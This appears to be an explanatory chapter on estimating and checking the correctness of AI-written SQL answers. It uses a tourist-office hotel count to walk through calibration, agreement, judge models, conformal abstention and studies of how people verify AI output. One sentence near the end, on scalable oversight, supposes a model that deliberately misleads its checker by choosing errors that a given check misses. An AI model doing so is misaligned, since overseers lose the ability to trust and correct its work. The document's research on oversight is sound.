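A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that about 90 of 100 replies with a score of 0.9 are right. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the assistant halved all its calibrated scores, the AUROC would stay the same, but about 90 of 100 replies with a score of 0.45 would be right.

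Confidence scores are usually too high. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, Song, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to score an agent's answers from hospital records using the agent's log. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the queries, the program scored 44% of the answers at 0.9 or above, but only 71% of those were right. A builder can correct this by scoring the agent's answers to many questions whose correct answers are known, then replacing each score with the share of answers at that score that were right. The tourist office would need far more than five such questions.

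### How high the score has to be

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Say a right answer is worth one point to the user, a wrong one costs her λ points, and a withheld one is worth nothing. If the answer is right with probability p, showing it gains her p − (1 − p)λ points on average. That is positive when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer would do as much harm as a right one would do good, the user should accept any answer with a confidence score above 50%. If it would do four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and at nine times it is 90%. The conference organiser who is about to sign contracts needs a much higher score than someone who only wants to know whether Porto Claro is a big resort.

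Song and colleagues applied these thresholds to GPT-4o, now an old model. When a wrong answer was treated as being as bad as withholding a correct one, the system answered 55% of the questions instead of 84%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 54% to 69%. When a wrong answer was treated as nine times as bad, the system withheld almost every answer, because only three of the 2,101 test questions had a corrected score above 0.9. That was the right decision for such a weak system, but it would not help a doctor who needed a number.

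### Agreement among repeated answers

The usual way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often the results match. *ReToolSQL* (2026) argues that different mistakes tend to produce different results, while correct queries all return the same one.

For the hotels of Porto Claro, five runs could look like this:

| Run | What the query does | Result |
|---|---|---|
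| 1 | Counts rows | 240 |
| 2 | Counts the values of `property_id` | 240 |
| 3 | Counts the different values of `property_id` | 240 |
| 4 | Makes a list of hotels, then counts the list | 240 |
| 5 | Ignores capital letters in the city's name | 240 |

All the runs agree, and the number is wrong. Runs 3 and 5 include precautions, but these don't help because each duplicate has its own `property_id` and ignoring capitals doesn't match "Pto." with "Porto". None of the queries filters on `status`. The model received the same question and schema each time, so even fifty runs wouldn't supply the facts it lacked.

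The right answer can also have lower agreement than a wrong one. Suppose one run lists the values in the `city` column, finds the abbreviation, and also fixes the other mistakes. It returns the correct number, 235, while the other four runs return 240. Agreement is then 0.2 for 235 and 0.8 for 240.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in science and mathematics questions in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For GPT-4.1 on multiple-choice science questions, they reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers by assuming only that the model tends to choose a particular option on each question and draws its answers independently. If a model tends to choose a wrong answer, more samples only show that tendency more clearly. They call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". They also cite earlier work in which such consistent errors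 were no rarer in larger models.

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared signals for predicting whether a database query is correct, using 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the most common one. Agreement among the eight on the text of the query had an AUROC of 0.68, and agreement on the result had an AUROC of 0.61. Whether the query ran and returned rows had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

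GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and only 45% of its queries were right. With GPT-4.1-mini, which got 52% right, agreement on the text reached 0.64. Current models make far fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to detect.

### The model's stated confidence

A user might ask the assistant how sure it is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested this with five models, which read tables from Wikipedia directly instead of writing SQL. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 89% to 99.5%, but their accuracy ranged from 66% to 76%. GPT-4o was both the most accurate and the most confident. Its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception at 0.81.

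On a harder set of questions, the methods in which a model rated itself had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77, while the methods that checked whether answers agreed had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86. One agreement method presents the same table in four file formats and compares the answers. On the Wikipedia tables, more than 85% of answers were right when all four matched, and less than 40% were right when fewer than three matched.

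Asking the model to check its work first doesn't fix its overconfidence. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review each query, revise it if necessary and state how confident it was. For 99% of the revised queries, the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 46.8% of those queries were right. The review raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

These models are all older, and newer ones may be better at estimating whether their answers are correct. But if an assistant says "Yes, I'm confident" about almost every answer, that reply tells the user very little about whether this count is right.

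### A second model as judge

A judge is a model that reads the question and the finished query and estimates whether the query is right. In Richardson's study, judges also saw the schema and BIRD's written hints, but not the query's result. They did better than agreement:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the result | 0.61 |
| Agreement on the text of the query | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.72 |
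| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude together | 0.82 |

The pair did best because the two companies' models often made different mistakes. Their combined score was also well calibrated after Richardson fitted it to questions with known answers. But at 0.82, a wrong query still scores higher than a right one in almost one comparison out of five.

This is far from a solution, because it leaves most questions unanswered. With all the signals combined and a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the system could answer 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. With agreement alone, no threshold kept the share of wrong answers to 40% or less.

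Judges had their largest advantage on simpler queries, those without arithmetic, grouping or nested steps, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.64 and the GPT-4o judge 0.76. According to Richardson, models are often unanimously wrong on simple queries, and a judge can catch such an error because it looks at what the query computes. The Porto Claro count fits this pattern fairly well. But where the reference query needed a `DISTINCT`, the judge's AUROC was only 0.64, so it might well miss the duplicate hotels.

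The judge would struggle with the 25 hotels under "Pto. Claro". It can detect from the original query that nothing excludes closed hotels, but the abbreviation appears in neither the query nor the schema. When Richardson varied the information given to the GPT-4o-mini judge, adding the schema made no difference, and adding the written hints raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72. If the office wrote down how its staff spell the city's name, that note could help both the judge and the model that writes the query.

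A company can also train its own judge on past questions. Richardson's trained judges scored 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training. On new databases they scored about 0.66, below the 0.71 that GPT-4o scored by the same measure without such training.

### Rules that look for known faults

A program can also check for particular faults without judging the whole query. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested such rules on queries that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for BIRD. With CHESS, the most accurate of the four systems tested, 98% of the queries flagged by a rule for abnormal results were wrong, but the rule caught only 13% of all wrong queries. A rule for conditions that match no rows was right about 81% of the queries it flagged and caught 11% of the wrong ones.

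Combining all the signals, including several from a language model, caught 45% of the wrong queries, but about half of the alarms were false. The rules are useful because an alarm from a good one is strong evidence of an error, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a query is right. In the Porto Claro query, both conditions match plenty of rows, there is no join to get wrong, and 240 is not an abnormal result.

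The program that Song and colleagues trained searches the whole log for warning signs such as error messages and repeated attempts. It was best at spotting mistakes by weak models. Its AUROC was 0.92 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which got 22% of its answers right, and 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose failed runs look much like its successful ones. Song and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as agents improve and "their failures get quieter".

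### A score that failed and the rule that replaced it

Most of these signals come from experiments, but Venkat and Anjali examined a score built for a commercial product that their own company develops. The score averaged several grades, such as whether the query's tables exist, whether the reply covers the whole question and whether five sampled answers agree. The system showed the answer if the score was 0.80 or above, added a warning if it was between 0.60 and 0.80, and withheld the answer if it was below 0.60. The designers chose the weights and thresholds by judgement and never measured how well they worked.

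The confidence score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. On BIRD, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers, it had an AUROC of 0.624. It withheld 44% of the wrong answers, but also 36% of the right ones. Most of the loss in AUROC came from setting the score to the lower of two values, one for agreement and one for a checklist of faults. The checklist value dropped to zero whenever the reply contained an unsupported claim, even in a side remark that had no bearing on the number, so agreement no longer counted for those replies. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.721, so combining it with the checklist in this way lost much of the useful information.

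Venkat and Anjali then wrote a new rule. The score is the share of the five runs that agree with the answer, including the run that produced it. The system shows the answer if four or five runs agree, shows it with a warning if three agree, and withholds it if fewer do. Other checks can only lower the score. For example, the system withholds the answer if there is a bad join, and adds a warning if a number doesn't appear in the trace.

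They fixed this rule and its thresholds before generating any answers for Spider, so they couldn't adjust it to fit the results. On Spider, the old score had an AUROC of 0.566 and the new rule 0.725. The share of right answers withheld fell from 49.0% to 8.8%. This is how the new rule sorted the 983 answers:

| Decision | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 692 | 31 | 95.7% |
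| Show with a warning | 138 | 16 | 89.6% |
| Withhold | 80 | 26 | 75.5% |
| All answers | 910 | 73 | 92.6% |

A confidence score benefits the user modestly. It reduces the share of wrong answers from about one in 14 to about one in 23 among those shown without a warning. But she gets no answer to one question in nine, even though three quarters of the withheld answers are right, and 31 of the 73 wrong answers still reach her without a warning.

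Whether she would want the withheld answers depends on how serious a mistake would be. At 75.5%, they are good enough for someone who needs only a rough idea and accepts anything above 50%, but the organiser with a threshold of 90% is better off without them. The software can't determine which of these users is asking, so it might be better to show the number with its estimated reliability and let her decide.

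AUROC rose mostly because the old score was so poor. The old score had withheld 486 answers on Spider, and 92% of them were right, the same share as among all answers, so it did no better than withholding answers at random. Agreement alone had an AUROC of 0.749, slightly above the new rule's, and showed 90% of the answers without a warning at nearly the same accuracy (95.5%). The extra checks removed 157 right answers and 9 wrong ones from that group.

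The test has other weaknesses. A language model graded the answers, and people checked only ten of its grades. There were 73 wrong answers, fewer than the 100 that Venkat and Anjali had set in advance as the minimum for a precise result. But they published findings unfavorable to their product, including that the rule they had chosen was not the best one they tried.

### Judges compared with agreement

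Richardson found that judges beat agreement, but Venkat and Anjali got a less clear result. Their product already used GPT-5 mini to list faults in each answer. Used as a score, that list had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.63, far below that of agreement. They then asked GPT-5.1 directly how likely each answer was to be right, which is closer to what Richardson did. This judge beat agreement on Spider (0.81 against 0.75), tied with it on one run of BIRD and did worse on another.

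One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-5.1 was judging its own answers, while Richardson's best judges were stronger than the model that wrote the queries, and one came from another company. Self-judging can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini also beat agreement when it judged its own queries, though by a smaller margin. How the studies decided which answers were right doesn't explain the difference. Richardson required results to match the reference, and when Venkat and Anjali did the same, their judge still did worse than agreement in every test.

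The two studies do agree that adding a model from another company helps. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once. Its results differed from 28% of GPT-5.1's answers, 81% of which were right. This implies that about 97% of the answers on which the two models matched were right. Ranking answers with equal agreement by whether the two models matched raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.800.

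A user with access to two companies' assistants can compare their answers herself if both can query the same database. A mismatch is only a mild warning, because the second assistant may be wrong. A match is more reassuring than five identical answers from one assistant, but the second company's model can't see the abbreviation in the schema either. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

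### A promised limit on errors

Some systems go further and promise a limit on how often they return a wrong answer. The method, conformal abstention, chooses the threshold from past questions with known answers. Suppose the tourist office has 199 of these and wants a limit of 10%. It counts the wrong answers that each threshold would let through, adds one to allow for the next question, and divides by 200:

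| Lowest score shown | Answers shown | Wrong answers shown | (Wrong + 1) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 180 | 35 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 25 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 120 | 19 | 10% |

The office picks 0.8, the lowest of these thresholds that meets the limit. If new questions resemble the old ones, the system has at most a 10% chance of returning a wrong answer to the next question.

The 10% limit applies to all questions, including those the system doesn't answer, so it is easy to misread as a limit on errors among the answers shown. In the example, 19 of the 120 answers shown are wrong, or about one in six.

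A limit on errors among the answers shown would be more useful to her, but meeting it can require withholding many answers. If a system gets 30% of all questions wrong, it has to withhold at least (0.3 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 22%, of its answers to bring the error rate of the rest down to 10%. Withholding 22% would be enough only if every withheld answer were wrong, and no score described here is nearly that good.

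The promise also holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. It may fail if the kind of question changes, for instance if the office collected its 199 questions from its own staff and then opened the assistant to tourists.

Liu and colleagues found a further problem, which is that the promise depends on who decides what counts as wrong. They set a limit of 10% for their four models on Spider-Realistic, using agreement among 50 sampled queries as the score and the benchmark's own database to decide which answers were right. When they judged the same answers on their dozens of artificial databases, the error rates were 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher. The SQL experts' verdicts on two of the models gave different rates again:

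| Who or what decides | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Dozens of test databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The systems stayed within the promised error rate according to the benchmark's labels, but experts judged that they returned a wrong answer about twice as often as promised. Stricter automatic testing underestimated the error rate for one model and overestimated it for the other.

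Faulty reference queries are part of the reason. One question asks which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the reference query sorts the values alphabetically, which puts 9 above 10, and returns a Citroën instead of the correct answer, a Mazda. The threshold is then set partly from faulty labels like this one.

If the tourist office used the original Porto Claro query to label its past questions, the guarantee would only limit how often the assistant's answers differ from the office's own mistaken answers.

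### Declining without a score

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a system that doesn't need to estimate its confidence. People write a fixed set of questions that the system can answer, each with its own query. A language model helps work out which question the user means, and the system states that question in plain words, such as "the number of open hotels in Porto Claro, not counting aparthotels". A conventional program runs the query only after the user confirms that this is the question they meant. If no stored question fits, the system declines to answer.

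Wu objects that confidence scores come too late, after a model has written a query that nobody can vouch for. Wu writes that an assistant that is right 85% of the time but can't indicate when "has removed the analyst and kept the uncertainty". With fixed questions, a language model can still misunderstand what the user wants, but the user has a chance to notice that before seeing a number.

The design resembles the approved definitions in a semantic layer and has the same limits. It can't answer a question that nobody has prepared, and a mistake in a stored query affects everyone who asks that question. Wu, who led the development of such a system at Apple, describes two years of use but gives no figures for its accuracy or for how many questions it declined.

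## Judge how much a user's check is worth

A confidence score lets some wrong answers through, so the user in Porto Claro may still have to check the number herself. She can read a restatement, try the query on four rows, or sort the list of hotels. Each check helps only if she does it and notices the error.

### How often people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of these, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about whether they check its results, 75% reported checking at least some of the time and 13% reported always checking.

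A quarter of the 890 people compare results with other sources, often through a search engine. That works for public facts but not for a number from the tourist office's own table. Another 11% check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until something looks suspicious may skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. A count of 240 hotels doesn't look suspicious. Among those who don't check, some trust the AI, some use it only for unimportant things, and some think checking would waste the time the AI saved them.

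In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), Lee, Ward and colleagues watched 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design make charts with ChatGPT. The participants made 178 charts about films or cars in 60 sessions. Eight of the 20 voiced doubts about ChatGPT's output, and one said it could get "pretty big things wrong". But the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data or the calculation. In 26 of the sessions, the participant made a chart that was useless or hard to use, or wrote down a false conclusion.

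Some of what they missed was a choice between valid options. Two participants made nearly identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over the years, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had used the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Both trends can be correct. If a studio makes 10 films at $20 million each in one year and 40 at $10 million each in a later year, the average budget halves while the total doubles. Neither participant could have discovered the discrepancy by looking at only one chart.

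The survey and the chart study differ partly because "checking" can mean anything from a glance to a recalculation. The chart tasks also had no consequences for the participants, who might have been more careful with a report for their boss.

In its review of earlier studies, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. The people making charts doubted the result but relied on it anyway. A general warning that AI can make mistakes addresses only doubt, and such warnings had weak and mixed effects in the reviewed studies. Most people in the survey already knew that AI makes mistakes. They preferred being told to check the result, and some wanted to know how. For a hotel count, the instruction could be "sort the list by status and look for closed hotels."

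### Checking by people who can read SQL

People who know SQL should have an advantage because they can read the query. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL, and they could read and edit each query before running it. The other ten wrote their queries by hand. Everyone had the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints that named the columns to use.

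The group with the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the group writing by hand. With so few people, the gap in accuracy could be chance (p = 0.08). The data fit anything from a 39-point disadvantage for the tool to a 2-point advantage. One person's tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that session the scores are 50% and 64%. The two groups produced about the same number of right answers per hour of work, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 by hand.

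A current model would write more of the queries correctly than GPT-4o did. The more lasting result is that people who could read the queries still missed errors in them. In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. For example, when asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of 21 because it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams.

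Ipeirotis and Zheng also had recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud. If people could tell when they had the right answer, they should have sounded more satisfied on the questions they got right. The table shows the share of right answers with and without such remarks:

| What the participant voiced | With the tool | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at some point | 57% | 65% |
| No satisfaction | 38% | 67% |
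| Confusion at some point | 31% | 57% |
| No confusion | 67% | 88% |

Satisfaction didn't reliably predict a right answer in either group (p = 0.43 with the tool). Some of the remarks were about intermediate steps, such as "looks good" after one clause ran, rather than the final number. Confusion seems to be the better signal, though only four of the recorded people used the tool. A user who was confused while checking a count should probably take that more seriously than her relief at the end.

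The study can't show how good people were at catching the model's errors. The software didn't save the model's first query, so a wrong final answer could be an error the user either overlooked or introduced. Ipeirotis and Zheng call for an experiment that plants wrong queries and measures how many of them users catch.

### Source passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, planted errors in an AI's answers about news articles rather than a database. The AI had filled in a table with details from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. The researchers replaced some of the answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% were wrong. For instance, they changed one study's location from Scotland to Alberta.

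Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers with one kind of help. A third of them had the full article, a third had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

The overall scores were similar, at 86% right verdicts with the article, 83% with passages and 81% with explanations. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. From these two figures, one can work out roughly how many wrong answers they accepted. Let w be the wrong answers they accepted, as a share of all answers. Right answers that people accept add equally to the acceptance rate and to accuracy, so they cancel out when one subtracts accuracy from acceptance. What remains is the wrong answers accepted minus the wrong answers rejected:

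acceptance − accuracy = w − (0.30 − w)

With explanations, the left side is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, so w is about 0.18. This is 60% of all the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table:

| Help | Seconds per correct verdict | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% |

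The last two columns are estimates that assume exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, but the pattern is clear. People with explanations were fastest and missed most of the errors. Their overall score stayed close to the others because they also accepted nearly every right answer, and right answers outnumbered wrong ones. People with passages distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the full article, and took less time, but they were more likely to reject both kinds.

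In the experiment, the researchers instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones, while telling participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was right. An AI that was really looking for errors would have misled them less. But a user who asks an assistant "Why is it 240?" is also asking for a justification, and may well get a convincing one for a wrong number.

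### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

One explanation for these results is that support helps only if it makes checking take less effort than doing the work again. Blanchard and colleagues make part of this argument. They say a source lets the reader check the answer with little effort, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier argument by Fok and Weld that explanations should help people assess whether an answer is correct.

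In Porto Claro, the assistant might explain that it "carefully counted all open hotels and removed duplicates". The user can read this in seconds, but to find out whether it is true, she would have to look for closed hotels and duplicates herself, which is most of the original work. A list with a `status` column takes longer to read, but she can sort it and find the closed hotels in a minute. So the effort that matters is the effort of finding an error, and an explanation that is very quick to read may not reduce it.

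This fits the experiment with the news articles, where passages made errors easier to find and explanations only made it easier to reach a verdict. It also fits what Goyal and colleagues found with an older question-answering model. One of their questions asked for the non-Swedish actress in a film, and the model answered Alicia Vikander. The on-screen text about the film didn't mention that Vikander is Swedish. People accepted 61% of the wrong answers when they lacked the background they needed for questions like this, and 47% when the researchers added it. They accepted right answers just as often with the added background.

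Making a check easier than redoing the work gives people a reason to do it, but doesn't guarantee that they will do it, or do it attentively. Those 47% were wrong answers that people accepted even though everything they needed to check them was on the screen. The extra background also seemed to make people more confident when their judgement was wrong. Some people in the survey didn't check at all because any check was an extra step.

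### Support that helped

Some tools do help people verify answers. *Default judgments* are court rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit, and someone has to check whether the documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps with this review by citing the documents. People with the assistant were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time than people without it. Their confidence rose only slightly, roughly in line with their accuracy. These results are what we'd expect if tools help by making answers easier to check, since a citation sends the reviewer straight to the passage where she can check a point.

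*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a hotel count, using a chatbot that analyses visits to an online shop. When a user points at a number in the reply, she sees the steps behind it, such as which visitors the chatbot counted, without any code.

In the first of two experiments with 90 people each, people rated the accuracy of statements that were all correct. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the statements at 2.55 when shown these steps, 2.44 when shown program code and 0.93 when shown neither. More than half of the people who saw code had little or no programming experience, so code seems to reassure even people who can hardly read it. Because no statement was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the steps or the code helped people judge accuracy or just made them more trusting.

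In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. One said that a shop had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844. Another gave a percentage for older visitors that the program had calculated for all ages, much like a hotel count without the condition on `status`. People who saw the steps rated the wrong statements as less accurate than the other two groups did. But the display had already marked those statements in red and highlighted the conflicting value, so people only had to believe the warning. This is good evidence that people will act on a specific warning, but it doesn't show that they would have found the missing filter without one.

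In the studies of editable restatements, people also completed more tasks correctly than with older tools. The support that worked in these studies pointed users to something specific they could look at or change.

### Experiments on scalable oversight

Researchers who study scalable oversight want to know how much a person's check is worth on much harder tasks. An early experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was encouraging because people who chatted with an unreliable model answered more questions correctly than either they or the model did alone.

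In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and suggested a less encouraging reason for part of this gain. On the exam questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model, and those who got a question wrong had exchanged more messages on average than those who got it right (5.6 against 4.5). Perhaps people answered the questions they knew on their own and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

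Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four options. She gets 40 + 15 = 55 right. The model gets 60% right on any kind of question. If she uses this strategy, answering the 40 she knows and copying the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 36 = 76. That is better than her 55 or the model's 60, yet she hasn't caught any of the errors in the answers she copied. A better model would raise the combined score further without her catching any more errors.

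The transcripts don't prove that people did this, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear for the long stories, where people had no time to learn the answers themselves. But the example shows why a team's score can rise even if the person provides no oversight where it is needed.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers. The 48 questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw answers from GPT-4, now an old model, and knew that it was usually but not always right. They had about 20 minutes per question to research the answer online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to look into for each question.

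The list didn't help. People with it got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted them all without any research would have done just as well.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The user in Porto Claro would make the same mistake if a list of real, open hotels made her surer that none were missing.

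It is possible to give people better help with checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which people checked facts in replies by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. But people were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the team gave those sentences to people and tested which parts of the AI's work to show them.

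Search results and quotations from web pages raised people's accuracy on these sentences from 69% to 73%. People with this help did better than unaided people when the AI's own verdict was right (79% against 71%) and no worse when it was wrong (64% against 62%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong.

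When several people voted on each of the 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people also had the search results and quotations. This shows that people can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are if they judge the cases where it is weak and get evidence instead of a verdict.

In a later round, when the people had more practice and scored 82.7% on the full set without help, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences. Showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, now reduced accuracy. A check that helps a newcomer at the tourist office may not help a colleague who has used the database for a year, so the office would have to test it on both.

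### From hotel counts to harder tasks

How people behave with a hotel count seems to carry over to other cases. In tasks as different as charts, news articles and surgery questions, people let plausible answers through, and in several of these tasks a confident verdict or a failure to find anything wrong made them more trusting. There is no reason to expect them to do better when the answer is harder to judge.

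The shortcuts carry over less well, since many legal opinions and research plans have no equivalent of four test rows or a list to sort. Errors in the Porto Claro query are also accidental and may happen to be easy to find, but researchers studying scalable oversight have to consider a model that might deliberately mislead the person checking it. Such a model could choose errors that a particular check misses.

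The biggest difference is that an analyst can find the true number of hotels in the table, while experts on harder tasks may need weeks to reach a verdict or may never agree.

Researchers can still add errors to work that experts consider sound. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had removed information instead of adding something false. Omissions are hard to spot for the same reason that a condition missing from a restatement is.

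Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a high score is hard to interpret. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would catch all the inserted errors.

### Plant errors and count what people catch

The tourist office could test a check in this way:

1. An analyst collects 40 questions and works out the correct answers.
2. She puts a mistake into half of the queries, such as a missing condition, and keeps only changes that give a wrong but plausible number.
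3. Users see the 40 answers in random order, with the check, and accept or reject each one. A second group sees only the numbers.
4. The office records how many wrong answers each group catches, how many right answers it rejects, and how long it takes.

Suppose the check is a restatement of the query, and a typical user in each group does as follows:

| What she sees | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
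|---|---|---|
| Number only | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Number and restatement | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

When she sees only the number, she rejects 25% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, so her check hardly distinguishes between them. When she also sees the restatement, she rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones.

Half of the answers in the test are wrong, which would be far too many for a real assistant. If one answer in ten is wrong in normal use, the same rates give this result for 100 answers:

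| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 81 | 9 |
| 10 wrong answers | 4 | 6 |

Of the 85 answers she accepts, 4 are wrong, or about 5%, compared with 10% if she accepted everything. But 9 of her 15 rejections are false alarms. Judged by accuracy alone, she would do better without the check, because she makes the correct decision 87 times and accepting everything would be correct 90 times. The check stops her from using 6 wrong numbers but makes her reject 9 right ones. Leaving aside the time it takes, it is worthwhile if using a wrong number does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

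A check's worth also depends on how long it takes. Suppose the user takes 5 minutes to read the restatement, and the analyst needs 60 minutes to count the hotels properly. If the analyst recounts only the 15% of answers the user rejects, each answer takes an average of 5 + 0.15 × 60 = 14 minutes of work, compared with 60 if the analyst recounts everything. If the check took 51 minutes, the average would also be 60, and the office might as well have the analyst recount every answer, since that would also catch the other four errors.

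Twenty planted errors are too few to measure precisely how often a user catches errors. A user who catches 12 of the 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the user catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

The result also depends on which errors the analyst plants. Suppose she used five of each kind:

| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
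| Counts each hotel once per room | 5 of 5 |
| Includes closed hotels | 4 of 5 |
| Counts duplicates | 2 of 5 |
| Misses an unusual spelling | 1 of 5 |

If half of the assistant's real errors were missed spellings, a fifth closed hotels, a fifth duplicates and a tenth repeated rooms, the user would catch only 44% of them instead of 60%. The office should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error separately and plant the kinds of errors its assistant makes.

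Even then, planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. The old confidence score that Venkat and Anjali tested withheld only 44% of the model's own wrong answers. When they planted errors in correct answers, it withheld every answer with an error that a fixed rule could detect and 70% to 90% of those that needed a model's judgement. However, it had already withheld about a third or more of these answers before they planted the errors. They recommend reporting the rates for real and planted errors side by side. To do this, the tourist office could record real errors that come to light later and whether the user had accepted the number.

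A test like this measures how well people check when someone has asked them to. To find out whether they check without being asked, the office could plant a few errors in its normal replies and record whether anyone opens the restatement. It would have to tell its staff beforehand that it does this, and correct each number before anyone uses it.

Suppose users open the restatement for a quarter of all answers, whether or not the answer is wrong, and catch 60% of the errors when they do. They would then catch 15% of all errors. A perfect restatement would raise this to 25%. Getting users to open the existing one for half of the answers would raise it to 30%.
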